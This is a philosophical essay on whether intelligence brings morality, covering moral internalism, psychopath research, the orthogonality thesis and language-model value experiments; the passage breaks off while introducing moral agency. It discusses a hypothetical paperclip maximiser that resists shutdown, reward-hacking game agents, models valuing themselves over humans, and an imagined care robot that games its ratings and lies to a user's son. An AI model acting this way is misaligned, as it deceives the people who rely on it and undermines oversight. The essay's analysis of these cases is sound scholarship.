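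She also has to say in advance how she would treat an apparent counterexample, such as a being that plans, deliberates and keeps its resolutions, but treats everyone else's reasons only as information it can exploit. If she denies that it is an agent only because it lacks concern for others, she makes the same move as Flew's Scotsman. If she says that it is an agent whose reasoning is faulty, she makes a claim that other people can check. Proving that claim would be a discovery about agency, even if every step of the proof were conceptual, and the proof would apply to any machine that could reason in the relevant sense. But it would show only what the machine was committed to doing. The machine might still be like Kant's villain, who can reason and wishes he were better, but behaves badly anyway.

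## Whether a being can judge that something is wrong and not care

Kant's villain behaves badly but wishes he were better. Moral internalists think that every sincere moral judgement brings some motivation of this kind, so nobody can judge that she ought to keep a promise and be wholly indifferent to keeping it. If they are right, knowing what is right might be enough to make a machine want to do it.

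Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, used this idea against a leading theory of what a superintelligent machine would want. Part of that theory is the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. As Dung sets it out, the argument goes like this:

1. There are objective moral truths.
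2. These truths are knowable, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Necessarily, whoever sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is motivated to do it.
4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

Häggström does not claim to have refuted the theory, and describes his criticisms of it as "far from conclusive".

The premises are fairly popular. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers, in which 65.35% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 25.88% towards anti-realism. They were more evenly divided about motivation, with 41.18% favouring internalism and 44.80% externalism, the view that a person can make a moral judgement without being motivated by it. The survey had no question about moral scepticism, the view that we cannot know moral truths, but Dung says this view plays only a minor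 role in current debates.

We cannot tell from the survey figures how many metaethicists accept both realism and internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists. If so, the true share is smaller.

The two views are hard to combine because of an argument that goes back to David Hume. Suppose a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. For example, a man who believes it is raining will take an umbrella only if he wants to stay dry. If moral judgements necessarily move people to act, it seems to follow that they are not beliefs, and then it is hard to see how a superintelligence could know that killing is wrong. To hold both views, a philosopher has to say that moral beliefs are an exception, or find another way to connect a belief with a motive.

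Even if the premises are true, the conclusion is weaker than it looks, because internalists usually claim only that someone who makes a moral judgement has some motivation to act on it. A man may judge that he ought to visit his sick father, feel slightly inclined to go, and go fishing instead. Shankar, who defends internalism, distinguishes having a moral motivation from acting on it. A superintelligence that weakly wanted to spare us and strongly wanted something else would satisfy step 4.

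### The amoralist

The usual objection to step 3 is the amoralist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes this figure as an apparently rational, strong-willed person who seems to make moral judgements but is utterly indifferent to them. One example would be a woman on a hospital's ethics committee who can explain better than any of the doctors why it is wrong to deceive a patient, but who is draining her aunt's savings. If anyone asks her whether this is wrong, she says that of course it is, and she carries on without unease.

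The philosopher David Brink used the amoralist to defend externalism. In his view, a moral judgement motivates only people who already have a suitable desire, such as a desire to be fair. The ethicist has no such desire, so her judgement about her aunt's money doesn't motivate her. Strong internalism, the claim in step 3, implies that such a person is impossible, so it is false if we can coherently imagine her.

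R. M. Hare, who thought that sincere moral judgements prescribe conduct, replied that amoralists use moral words in inverted commas. On his account, when the ethicist says that taking the money is wrong, she means that other people call it "wrong", much as an atheist might tell a tourist that a spring is "holy". This is plausible if she is only repeating conventional opinion, but less so if she has told the whole committee that something they all accept is wrong, since she can't then be reporting what they call wrong.

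Michael Smith argued that amoralists have not mastered moral concepts. He compared them to a person blind from birth who has learned, with a machine's help, to apply colour words as reliably as anyone else. We may hesitate to say that this person has the concept of red, and Smith thinks we should hesitate similarly about the amoralist's concept of wrong. But the blind person lacks sight, and we can establish that without first deciding whether she understands "red". The amoralist lacks only the motivation, and whether understanding "wrong" requires it is the point in dispute. *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* (Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, 2011) reports that critics have found both Hare's and Smith's replies ad hoc.

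### Internalism with a condition attached

Strong internalism also has trouble with more ordinary cases. A man in a deep depression may judge that he ought to ring his daughter on her birthday and feel no inclination to. It would be odd to say that he doesn't know what "ought" means. Many internalists therefore defend conditional internalism, the view that, necessarily, a person who judges that she morally ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it *if she meets condition C*.

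What this implies for a machine depends on C. One proposal is that C means being psychologically normal, which exempts the depressed man. But a machine built only to make paperclips, Bostrom's standard example, could be working normally with no interest in morality. Another proposal, which Björklund and colleagues associate with John McDowell among others, is that C means being morally perceptive. On this view, a person with enough discernment sees what is right and is moved to do it. Anyone who expects a superintelligence to be very discerning would need a sign of discernment other than good behaviour. Otherwise, they could dismiss as undiscerning any machine that passed every ethics exam and kept killing.

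Smith's condition is practical rationality. He thinks that to judge an act right is to believe that one has a reason to do it. A woman who believes she has good reason to see a dentist but has no inclination to go is failing by her own standards. The depressed man is failing in the same way, so Smith can accept that he makes a moral judgement without being moved by it, but he cannot accept that an amoralist could be fully rational.

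An externalist can reply that the ethicist agrees that taking the money is wrong but denies that this gives her any reason to stop. If this position is coherent, then judging an act wrong is not the same as believing that one has a reason against it, and she need not be irrational.

Björklund and colleagues also mention the worry that the condition might make internalism vacuous. If "practically rational" means being moved by what one judges one ought to do, conditional internalism is only the claim that people who are moved by their moral judgements are moved by them, which any externalist can accept. But "rational" can also mean good at choosing means to one's ends, and almost everyone would agree that a superintelligence is rational in that sense. A careless defender of the thesis could switch between the two meanings, getting us to agree that the machine is rational because it plans well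 and then inferring that its moral judgements will move it because it is rational.

Smith's own condition avoids this. It requires a person's desires to fit her beliefs about her reasons, and an examiner could check for that in nonmoral matters such as dental appointments. But the paperclip machine could also meet the condition if it believed it had reason only to make paperclips. Smith would have to show that this belief is mistaken, just as constitutivists have to show that the ruthless strategist is mistaken about his rivals.

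### Motivation that belongs to someone else

Some internalists think that amoralists make sense only against a background of people who do care. A woman who once devoted herself to helping others might still say that a life of service is good, although she no longer cares about anyone but herself. It seems natural to say that she still holds her opinion but is no longer motivated by it. If she had never cared about other people, we might be less willing to say that she held the opinion.

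Björklund and colleagues call the resulting view deferred internalism. It holds that a person who makes a moral judgement must either be motivated by it or be suitably connected to other moral judgements that do motivate, such as her own earlier ones or those of her community. According to the communal version, one indifferent person in a society like ours could still make moral judgements, but a whole society that sorted acts into "right" and "wrong" and had never cared about the difference would not be making them.

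This form of internalism is probably the least reassuring for anyone worried about machines. A language model learns its moral vocabulary from people who are often moved by their moral judgements. If that connects the model closely enough to a community, it could make genuine moral judgements without ever having been motivated by one.

### What internalism implies about a machine that kills

In his reply to Häggström's argument, Dung assumes strong internalism rather than these weaker versions, and argues that the conclusion still gives us no protection. He points out that a superintelligence might fail to meet condition C, and that other motives might defeat the moral motivation, but he sets both points aside to make his task harder.

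His reason is that internalism is a claim about when we may correctly say that someone has made a moral judgement, not a prediction about what such judgements cause. Strong internalists allow that there could be a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers, gives good advice and has no inclination to behave well. They deny only that he genuinely judges that he ought to behave well. On their view, he may be using the words without meaning them, or he may lack the concepts.

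A superintelligence could say "killing is wrong" and then, without hesitation, turn all humans into paperclips. According to Dung, strong internalism is compatible with this but implies that the machine was not making a sincere moral judgement when it said that killing is wrong, which he remarks is not comforting.

A comparison by the philosopher Jon Tresan, which Björklund and colleagues recount, helps explain why. Every planet necessarily orbits a star, but that is because we don't count an object as a planet unless it does, not because planets have a nature that forces them to stay in orbit. So an astronomer can't use the definition of "planet" to find out whether a newly discovered ball of rock will stay in its orbit. She has to measure its speed and the forces acting on it.

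A defender of the argument might object that a machine incapable of moral judgement doesn't know the moral truths, whereas step 2 says that a superintelligence would. But if strong internalism is true, knowing that killing is wrong requires being motivated not to kill. A machine without that motivation wouldn't know that killing is wrong, even if it could apply moral principles to new cases and find mistakes in our reasoning about them. So nobody can show that a machine knows the moral truths just by showing that it is very intelligent, unless intelligence also guarantees the motivation, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

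The table applies each view to a machine that says killing is wrong, kills, and feels no reluctance whatsoever.

| View | What it implies about the machine |
|---|---|
| Strong internalism | It does not judge that killing is wrong |
| Conditional internalism | It does not judge that killing is wrong, or it does not meet the condition |
| Deferred internalism, communal version | It may judge that killing is wrong, if its judgements are suitably connected to ours |
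| Externalism | It may judge that killing is wrong, and not care |

Jesse Prinz has argued from psychological evidence that moral judgements are dispositions to feel certain emotions, and that they motivate people for that reason. Experiments could refute this form of internalism, so it is not the claim about concepts that Dung describes. But it doesn't support Häggström's argument either, because if moral judgements are emotional dispositions, a machine without emotions makes no moral judgements, however intelligent it is.

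### Psychopaths and schoolyard rules

Dung suggests that psychopaths might be real amoralists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, they typically reason normally and seem to understand the rules of their society, but often behave antisocially and show no guilt or remorse. The philosopher Adina Roskies coined "walking counterexamples" for people who appear to refute internalism this way.

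Whether psychopaths refute it depends on whether they make moral judgements. Much of the research on this uses a test that the psychologist Elliot Turiel developed for children. The experimenter describes a child who pushes another off a swing and a child who wears pyjamas to school. She asks whether each act is wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the school had no rule against it, and whether it would be wrong in another school or country. By age four, most children say that pushing is wrong whatever the rules are, and that wearing pyjamas is wrong only because of the rule.

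In a study published in 1995, James Blair gave a version of this test to ten psychopathic offenders of normal intelligence and ten other offenders, all charged with murder or manslaughter. The non-psychopaths answered much as ordinary adults do. The psychopaths treated moral and conventional transgressions alike. Blair reported similar results in 1997 for children with psychopathic tendencies.

Levy (2014) notes in *Psychopaths and blame* that the psychopaths tended to deny that any of the acts would be acceptable, whoever permitted it. They mistakenly treated breaking a dress code like hitting someone, as wrong even with permission. Some researchers explain this by a lack of empathy. If the psychopaths are unmoved by a victim's suffering, they may not see that it makes hitting wrong in a way that no authority can change. They may also have been trying to look reformed and condemned everything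 to be safe.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to reduce this second possibility. They tested 109 imprisoned offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy, using a forced choice to make it harder to impress an experimenter by condemning everything equally. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he told moral from conventional transgressions, but some components of psychopathy and IQ did help explain performance. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that the data were insufficient to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

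This is much better evidence than Blair's twenty offenders provided, but it does not prove that psychopaths understand morality as other people do. A forced choice may make the task easier, since anyone who has to sort acts into two groups knows there is a difference to look for. Turiel's test also may not isolate moral judgement. The philosopher David Shoemaker cites a study in which ordinary children stopped distinguishing moral from conventional transgressions once the experimenters matched them for seriousness.

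Other methods have not revealed a large deficit. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) report that recent studies of explicit moral judgement, including judgements about whether it is permissible to harm one person to save many, had found no consistent deficits in psychopaths. Several older studies of how psychopaths justify their moral views found none either. In 2013 Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong reviewed studies that used Turiel's test and five quite different tools, and tentatively concluded that any deficits seem subtle. Larsen describes a 2018 meta-analysis by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld that combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. The small differences it found were not robust, and the results did not rule out that psychopaths are as disposed to moral judgement as anyone else.

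If psychopaths judge much as other people do, the difference may lie in what they choose. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* describes an experiment in which 102 students read ten moral dilemmas and answered both "Is it acceptable to …?" and "Would you …?" for each. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say that they would do the utilitarian thing, such as harming one person to save several, but no more likely to say that it was acceptable. An externalist would expect this gap between judgement and choice. But the students were not offenders, they rated their own traits, and the choices were imaginary. In a later study of criminal offenders, *Rational, emotional, or both?*, total psychopathy scores had no meaningful association with moral decisions, although separate components did.

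Strong internalism requires only that someone who judges an act wrong has some motivation to avoid it, which other desires may outweigh. A psychopath would refute it only if he made the judgement and had no such motivation at all. A psychopath who robs a shop may have felt a slight reluctance that was too weak to stop him, so the robbery doesn't show that he felt none. Tests of moral judgement don't measure such reluctance.

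### Nichols and Kennett on the psychopath

Shaun Nichols and Jeanette Kennett have used psychopaths to support opposite conclusions about internalism. Nichols asked people without philosophical training about psychopaths, because philosophers' intuitions may be affected by their theories. Most thought that a psychopath can understand moral requirements and still lack the motivation to follow them. This suggests that the ordinary concept of moral judgement is not internalist.

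Kennett and Cordelia Fine looked at what psychopaths say and argued that their apparent moral judgements are too inconsistent to involve a real grasp of moral concepts. They wrote that psychopaths "do not mean what the rest of us mean when using moral terms". If so, psychopaths are not counterexamples to internalism, because they make no moral judgements to be indifferent to.

These conclusions are compatible. Nichols's survey is about what people are willing to call moral understanding, and his respondents may have been wrong about actual psychopaths. Nichols himself took Blair's results to show that psychopaths' moral concepts are impaired. But larger studies since then have weakened the case for a serious impairment, on which Kennett's defence of internalism depends. Victor Kumar takes the intermediate view that Blair's results show a partial grasp of moral concepts, and that psychopaths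 make "proto moral judgments".

Roskies based her challenge to internalism on people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. According to Björklund and colleagues, these patients do well on tests of moral reasoning, but their judgments of right and wrong don't seem to motivate them. Kennett and Fine questioned both parts of this description. So did Michael Cholbi, who doubted both that the patients had moral beliefs and that they lacked moral motivation.

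More data may not end the dispute. Antti Kauppinen has warned that philosophers on both sides will interpret the experiments using their own concept of moral judgement. Suppose a psychopath passes every test and feels nothing. An externalist will say that he judges without caring, and a committed internalist will say that the tests do not detect moral judgement. Internalists could make their view open to evidence only by saying beforehand which test results, excluding motivation, would count as a moral judgement.

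Kennett's reading would support internalism, but not the thesis that all sapient beings are moral. Fine and Kennett concluded in 2004 that psychopathic offenders cannot be considered moral agents, because they fail to understand the difference between moral and conventional wrongs. If so, some adults reason normally, pursue their goals and reflect on what they are doing, but are neither moral agents nor morally good. Heidi Maibom disagrees. She thinks psychopaths' awareness of norms and sanctions is enough to make them responsible. On her view they can be moral agents, but this does not prevent them from harming people.

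## Whether high intelligence limits what a being wants

A psychopath who robs people usually wants things that most of us want too, such as money or status, but a machine might want something much stranger. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the best-known denial that intelligence brings morality with it, is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something a being wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means, as a student who wants to be a doctor wants to pass chemistry. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph, at right angles, on which nearly every point stands for a possible mind.

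Bostrom's paperclip machine is superintelligent and wants only to have as many paperclips as possible. It would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, since being switched off would mean fewer paperclips, and a reason to use every available atom, including ours. It might turn the whole world into paperclips without hating anyone. Bostrom also mentions machines that want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to calculate the digits of pi. He thinks goals like these would be easier to build into a machine than human values.

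Bostrom blames anthropomorphism for our difficulty in imagining such minds, and borrows an example from Yudkowsky. Old science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably never asked why a creature with a completely different evolutionary history would find her attractive. An evolved alien might at least want to eat and to avoid injury, but an artificial mind need not care about either.

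### Why Bostrom and Armstrong avoid "reason" and "morality"

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong compares the orthogonality thesis to Hume's view that reason and morality are independent, but he calls "intelligence" and "final goals" "normatively thinner" concepts than reason and morality. A concept is normatively thick if applying it involves judging how someone ought to think or behave. Many philosophers use "rational" this way.

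Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain as we do, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday, even though he knows exactly how much it will hurt. Parfit argued that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because by "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The man could still use that skill to compare surgeons, foresee complications and get to the hospital on time.

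Bostrom can therefore defend the orthogonality thesis without refuting Kant. Even if every fully rational being would grasp the moral facts and act on them, a machine might plan very well while lacking whatever else full rationality requires. So if "sapient" means answerable to reasons, the orthogonality thesis and the claim that all sapient beings are moral could both be true. The paperclip machine would not count as sapient in that case, even though it could kill everyone.

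Armstrong thinks even "intelligence" has too many connotations, and would prefer "efficiency". He argues that it sounds plausible that all rational beings designed by humans would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all "superefficient algorithms" would accomplish the same task. He quotes an online commentator who asked how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. Armstrong counts something as an agent's goal if the agent brings about similar outcomes from very different starting positions, so a machine that ends up making ice cream wherever it starts has ice cream among its goals.

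But the word "algorithm" has connotations too. It makes us think of a chess program, which nobody expects to care about hunger. Yet Armstrong treats humans as algorithms, and some humans put feeding the hungry ahead of a game of chess.

### Whether orthogonality is itself true by definition

The orthogonality thesis can be as empty as the claim it denies. Armstrong admits that someone who thinks there are no moral facts could find the thesis too obvious to need defending, and one definition of intelligence makes it nearly empty.

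Suppose that "intelligent" means able to achieve any goal one has. An intelligent being could then, by definition, pursue paperclips as skilfully as charity. A brilliant surgeon who became clumsy whenever she tried to hurt someone would not count as intelligent. This definition rules out counterexamples to the orthogonality thesis, but it doesn't settle whether the clever machines engineers build are intelligent in this sense or are more like the surgeon.

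Now suppose that "intelligent" means good at achieving the goals one actually has, in many different surroundings. The surgeon is intelligent in this sense. The orthogonality thesis is no longer true by definition, because beings with certain goals might never be able to become good at achieving them. Intelligence could restrict a being's goals even though this definition doesn't mention what the goals are. Similarly, the definition of an equiangular triangle doesn't mention the lengths of its sides, but Euclid proved that they are always equal.

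The orthogonality thesis also has counterexamples, so it is not a tautology. Armstrong says it is false if taken literally. A being that wanted above all to be less intelligent would not stay intelligent for long, and a being that needed twenty years to check what its goal was could hardly function. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to be feasible. These exclusions are fair, since he states them in advance and they have nothing to do with morality. But someone who used Bostrom's phrase "more or less" to excuse every new exception would be arguing like Flew's Scotsman.

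### From a possible mind to a likely one

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for claims of very different strength. The weakest is that we can describe a brilliant being with a terrible final goal without contradicting ourselves. Bostrom notes that his thesis is about logical possibility and does not tell engineers how to give a superintelligence any particular goal. Almost anyone who understands his definitions will accept the weakest claim, but it is still a serious problem for the view that all sapient beings are necessarily morally good, if "sapient" means having goal-achieving intelligence.

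Armstrong thinks that if people can build machines as intelligent as humans, they can almost certainly build them with any goal a human can understand. In one of his arguments, a gunman threatens to kill a man unless he obeys. The man's final goal is to stay alive, but he will put all his intelligence into whatever the gunman orders, and the threat does not make him any less intelligent. An engineer could combine the two roles in one machine, where a simple program would count paperclips and punish the intelligent part whenever it failed to increase their number.

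Armstrong also argues that anyone who denies that an efficient being with a given goal could exist must believe that a human society would fail to build one even with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that such arguments reveal almost nothing about what developers will produce. Human motives resemble one another even though stranger motives are possible, and the same might be true of superintelligences. The forum post distinguishes three claims: that unfriendly machines are possible, that there is a substantial chance of them, and that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated. It warns that people may defend the first, which is easy, and then proceed as if they had established one of the others.

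The author polled members of the effective altruism community, where the orthogonality thesis is well known. In one poll, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In a second, worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The samples are tiny, and the author acknowledges that some respondents may have misunderstood the options.

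| Reading of the orthogonality thesis | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| The description of a brilliant being with a terrible final goal contains no contradiction | A proof that it contains one |
| People could build such a being | Something about minds or matter that prevents it |
| Training often produces such beings | A fair sample of highly intelligent systems in which they are rare |
| Intelligence and final goals are unrelated | A reliable correlation between them |

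None of these refutations would show that intelligent beings are morally good. High intelligence might rule out wanting only to count sand, for example, but still allow a being to want to rule everyone else. If intelligence and morality are correlated, more intelligent beings could also tend to be less moral.

### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

People who warn about superintelligence usually rely on the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct their argument like this:

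1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, that is, a risk of human extinction.

Müller and Cannon accept step 1 if "intelligence" means general intelligence, the kind humans have, which includes the ability to reflect on goals. They accept step 2 if the word means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. But the conclusion does not follow if "intelligence" changes meaning between the steps, as "moral being" did in the argument about the murderer.

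They then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both steps are about general intelligence, they see no good reason to accept step 2. Humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones, so a machine that greatly exceeded us in every kind of thinking should be able to as well.

If both steps are about instrumental intelligence, it is hard to see how the machine becomes dangerous. An ordinary chess program chooses moves well but has no information about the rest of the world. To threaten anyone, it would have to take account of facts beyond the board, such as that it can't win if somebody switches it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who must keep working out which goals matter and may give up a battle to win the war. They think a dangerous machine would have to be more like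 the general.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with a vastly improved Go-playing machine. It is supposed to be able to think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing all humans to improve its chances. They ask why it would never occur to such a machine that some things are more important than winning at Go. They still think a powerful instrumental system could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

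### Whether a paperclip maximiser could change its mind

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. In his view, a superintelligent Go machine could consider any thought that we can, including the thought that some things matter more than Go. But it could consider a thought without accepting it. For example, a more intelligent being can consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, but is less likely to believe it because it is false.

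Häggström applies this to the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the claim is false, and an intelligent machine will reject it. We could instead give moral words a meaning that doesn't depend on the machine's goal, for instance by defining "wrong" as "violates the Ten Commandments". The machine could then work out that killing everyone is wrong, but it would have no reason to care.

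He gives a similar account of why a paperclip machine would keep its goal. To decide whether to preserve ecosystems instead, it would need a standard for comparing the two goals, and its standard is the number of paperclips. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it would not switch. It would switch if doing so led to more paperclips, for example if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it changed its goal and offered it 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did.

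The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not simply see that ecosystems are more worthwhile than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it switched goals for that reason, its original goal must have been something like making paperclips until a worthier goal turned up, rather than maximising paperclips. This is very close to "no true Scotsman". If a goal counts as final only when no moral insight could change it, then no moral insight can ever change a final goal, however machines behave. Häggström concedes that his answer has "a bit of circularity" to it, because it assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible.

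Armstrong's way of identifying goals could remove the circularity. An examiner could establish that a machine steers towards paperclips from many different starting positions before giving it arguments about ecosystems. If it then steered towards something else, Häggström would have to accept that reflection had changed its goal.

Häggström also accepts that the paperclip machine would reform if there were moral facts that any sufficiently intelligent being could discover and would then act on. He doubts that such facts exist but does not rule them out, so he thinks the possibility lowers the risk without removing it. Even a morally good machine might not spare us. Bostrom has considered what would follow if it were right to maximise pleasure. Human brains are not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so the machine might have strong moral reasons to replace us with something that is.

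### Reasons to expect a connection

The philosopher Peter Singer thinks that reasoning tends to make people more impartial. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981) he compared reasoning to an escalator that can carry us further than we meant to go. A farmer who complains that a neighbour took his tools has to give a reason that would also apply if he had taken the neighbour's. If he keeps asking for such reasons, he may see that his own interests matter no more than anyone else's from a neutral point of view. Singer has suggested that if better reasoners are better able to take this point of view, there is some reason to expect superintelligent beings to do as much good as they can.

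But the farmer could admit that a neutral observer would not favour him, and still favour himself. The paperclip machine raises a different problem because it isn't selfish. It is already impartial between people, since it cares about none of them. Singer's argument would have to show that reasoning both stops a being from making an exception of itself and makes it care about others.

Peter Railton argues from how minds learn. Dung quotes his hypothesis that there is a "root connection" between learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation. If so, concern for ethics might be hard to remove from a very intelligent system without damaging its ability to solve problems. Railton supports this partly with evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths, although the larger studies of their moral judgement have found at most subtle deficits.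 Detecting an ethically relevant feature is also different from responding to it well, since a nurse and a torturer both need to notice when someone is in pain.

Some moral realists argue more directly. A superintelligence would have to know many mathematical truths, which nobody discovers just by looking. If it can discover those, it should also be able to discover that suffering is bad and that making paperclips does not justify killing. Similarly, the man who ignores future Tuesdays might see, if he thought hard enough, that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is.

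Many mathematical mistakes lead to contradictions, which a machine can detect, but the belief that only paperclips matter doesn't obviously contradict anything. A machine that started with that belief could make all its beliefs consistent and still hold it. A realist can reply that intelligence also includes an ability to see what is worth pursuing. That may be right, but then a machine's skill at planning wouldn't be enough to show that it had this ability.

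*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) uses biology to argue against the orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence and goals are unrelated. It argues that knowledge and values evolved together in living organisms because both serve survival and growth, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. It concludes that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden" and that completely separating intelligence from values is unrealistic. If this is also true of machines, the thesis is false. But survival and growth are not moral values, and a machine that wanted nothing else could be very dangerous.

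### Dung's reply, and why humans change their goals

Dung thinks that Railton's argument, like Müller and Cannon's, does not refute the orthogonality thesis. The thesis is about intelligence and final goals, and it allows a superintelligence to be the best moral reasoner in the world. If such a machine wanted only paperclips, it would have no motive to act on its moral conclusions, and normally no motive to change what it wanted.

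Dung recognises that Railton is making a claim about what is likely. If learning to be intelligent usually involves acquiring good goals, superintelligence might be much less dangerous even though a paperclip maximiser is possible. Dung's reply therefore works better against the claim that a superintelligence must be good than against the claim that it probably would be.

Another objection is that humans often change their final goals. A man who has lived for money may decide, after a friend's funeral, that money was never worth it. One of Dung's two replies is that our real final goals may be basic biological drives, such as the drives for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This seems too convenient. People have starved themselves to death for political causes, and if we count only the drives that people never revise as final goals, it becomes true by definition that humans never revise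 their final goals.

Dung also replies that machines may differ from humans in this respect. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a reward function scores the system's behaviour and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. He argues that almost any reward function can be used, and that a system can become extremely good at earning a reward that makes no sense. Some systems trained to play video games have learned to collect points by going round in circles forever instead of playing as the designers intended, and their skill did not lead them to a better goal.

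He leaves open whether many different reward functions could produce a superintelligence's broad abilities, and whether the point applies to systems trained in other ways. A program that circles to collect points also cannot reflect on its goal, so it is weak evidence about machines that can reflect on theirs.

Human changes of heart may not contradict Bostrom's view. He allows that an agent might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming someone motivated by compassion. Many people want to be better than they are, which could explain why reflection changes them. A machine could have this wish too, but Bostrom's arguments give no reason to think intelligence alone would produce it.

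### What language models prefer

Recent experiments on language models test whether values change as capability grows. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they preferred. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. For each model, they then looked for scores such that the model tended to choose the higher-scoring outcome. No scores fit perfectly if a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Such cycles became rarer as models grew, and for the largest models the chance of a cycle in a random set of three outcomes fell below 1%.

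Mazeika and colleagues found that greater capability seemed to make models' preferences more coherent, but coherent preferences need not be good. They also found cases in which models valued themselves over humans.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) doubt that models even become coherent as they become more capable. They took 100 outcomes of the same kind and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. For example, if a model prefers a drug that eases a disease to a new museum, it should be at least as likely to choose a drug that cures the disease over the museum. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, and a model passed a comparison only if improving the outcome never made the model less likely to choose it.

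| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model did worse than the middle one, but all three did better with time to reason. The test is strict, since one small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure, so these scores don't mean the models chose at random. But they make it harder to assume that every capable model has settled values.

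A system can also have an ability and fail to use it. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) measure goal-directedness by how fully a model uses its abilities, and most of the models they tested were not fully goal-directed. For example, most could estimate the height of a block reasonably well from noisy measurements when that was their only task, but did much worse when the estimate was one step in a larger task. A model that isn't fully goal-directed may not pursue any goal consistently enough to be either a paperclip maximiser or a reliable doer of good.

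*Value Portrait* (2025) measured the values of 44 models and found that two OpenAI models trained to reason step by step scored significantly higher on benevolence than the average of OpenAI's other GPT models. The paper suggests that step-by-step reasoning may strengthen certain ethical leanings. This result supports the claim that reasoning and benevolence usually go together, and counts slightly against the view that intelligence and goals are unrelated. But it involves only two models from one company, and their responses to test items may differ from what they would do.

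These experiments are evidence about what current training tends to produce. They can't show that a highly intelligent machine with terrible goals is impossible, or that every sapient machine must be good. Even for current training, the cause of the results is hard to identify. Developers train language models on human writing and then reward them for behaving acceptably. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that the vast majority of developers want machines whose motives are compatible with ours. Intelligence and good goals could therefore occur together in the machines they build even if neither causes the other.

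## What makes a machine a moral agent

A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons and answer for what it does. A machine trained to behave acceptably may never harm anyone and still lack these abilities. Philosophers disagree about what the abilities require, so the same machine can be a moral agent by one account and not by another.

Imagine that a household robot looks after an old woman called Edith and reminds her to take her heart pills. Every evening she rates its work from one to five, and it adjusts its routines to raise the rating. Edith hates the reminders, so after a few weeks the robot stops giving them. When her son calls to ask whether she is taking her pills, it says she is, because the truth would start an argument and lower the rating. Edith ends up in hospital. Her son then asks the robot whether it should have told him, and it explains clearly that deceiving him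 was wrong because he was relying on the answer and his mother's life depended on it. Suppose also that the robot is not conscious, so it feels nothing, including guilt.

The robot may be sapient in two senses: it plans well, which suggests goal-achieving intelligence, and it can give reasons for what it says, which suggests answerability to reasons. If it is sapient, it is a counterexample to the claim that all sapient beings are morally good. Whether it is also a counterexample to the claim that all sapient beings are moral agents depends on what a moral agent is.

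Some definitions of "moral agent" already require sapience. Under these definitions, it is trivially true that all moral agents are sapient, but it can still be an open question whether all sapient beings are moral.

### Floridi and Sanders: agency at a level of abstraction

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed the most permissive account in 2004. They begin with a "level of abstraction", a choice of which features of a system to observe. Edith's family observes what the robot says and does, while its engineers also observe the program that turns ratings into new routines.

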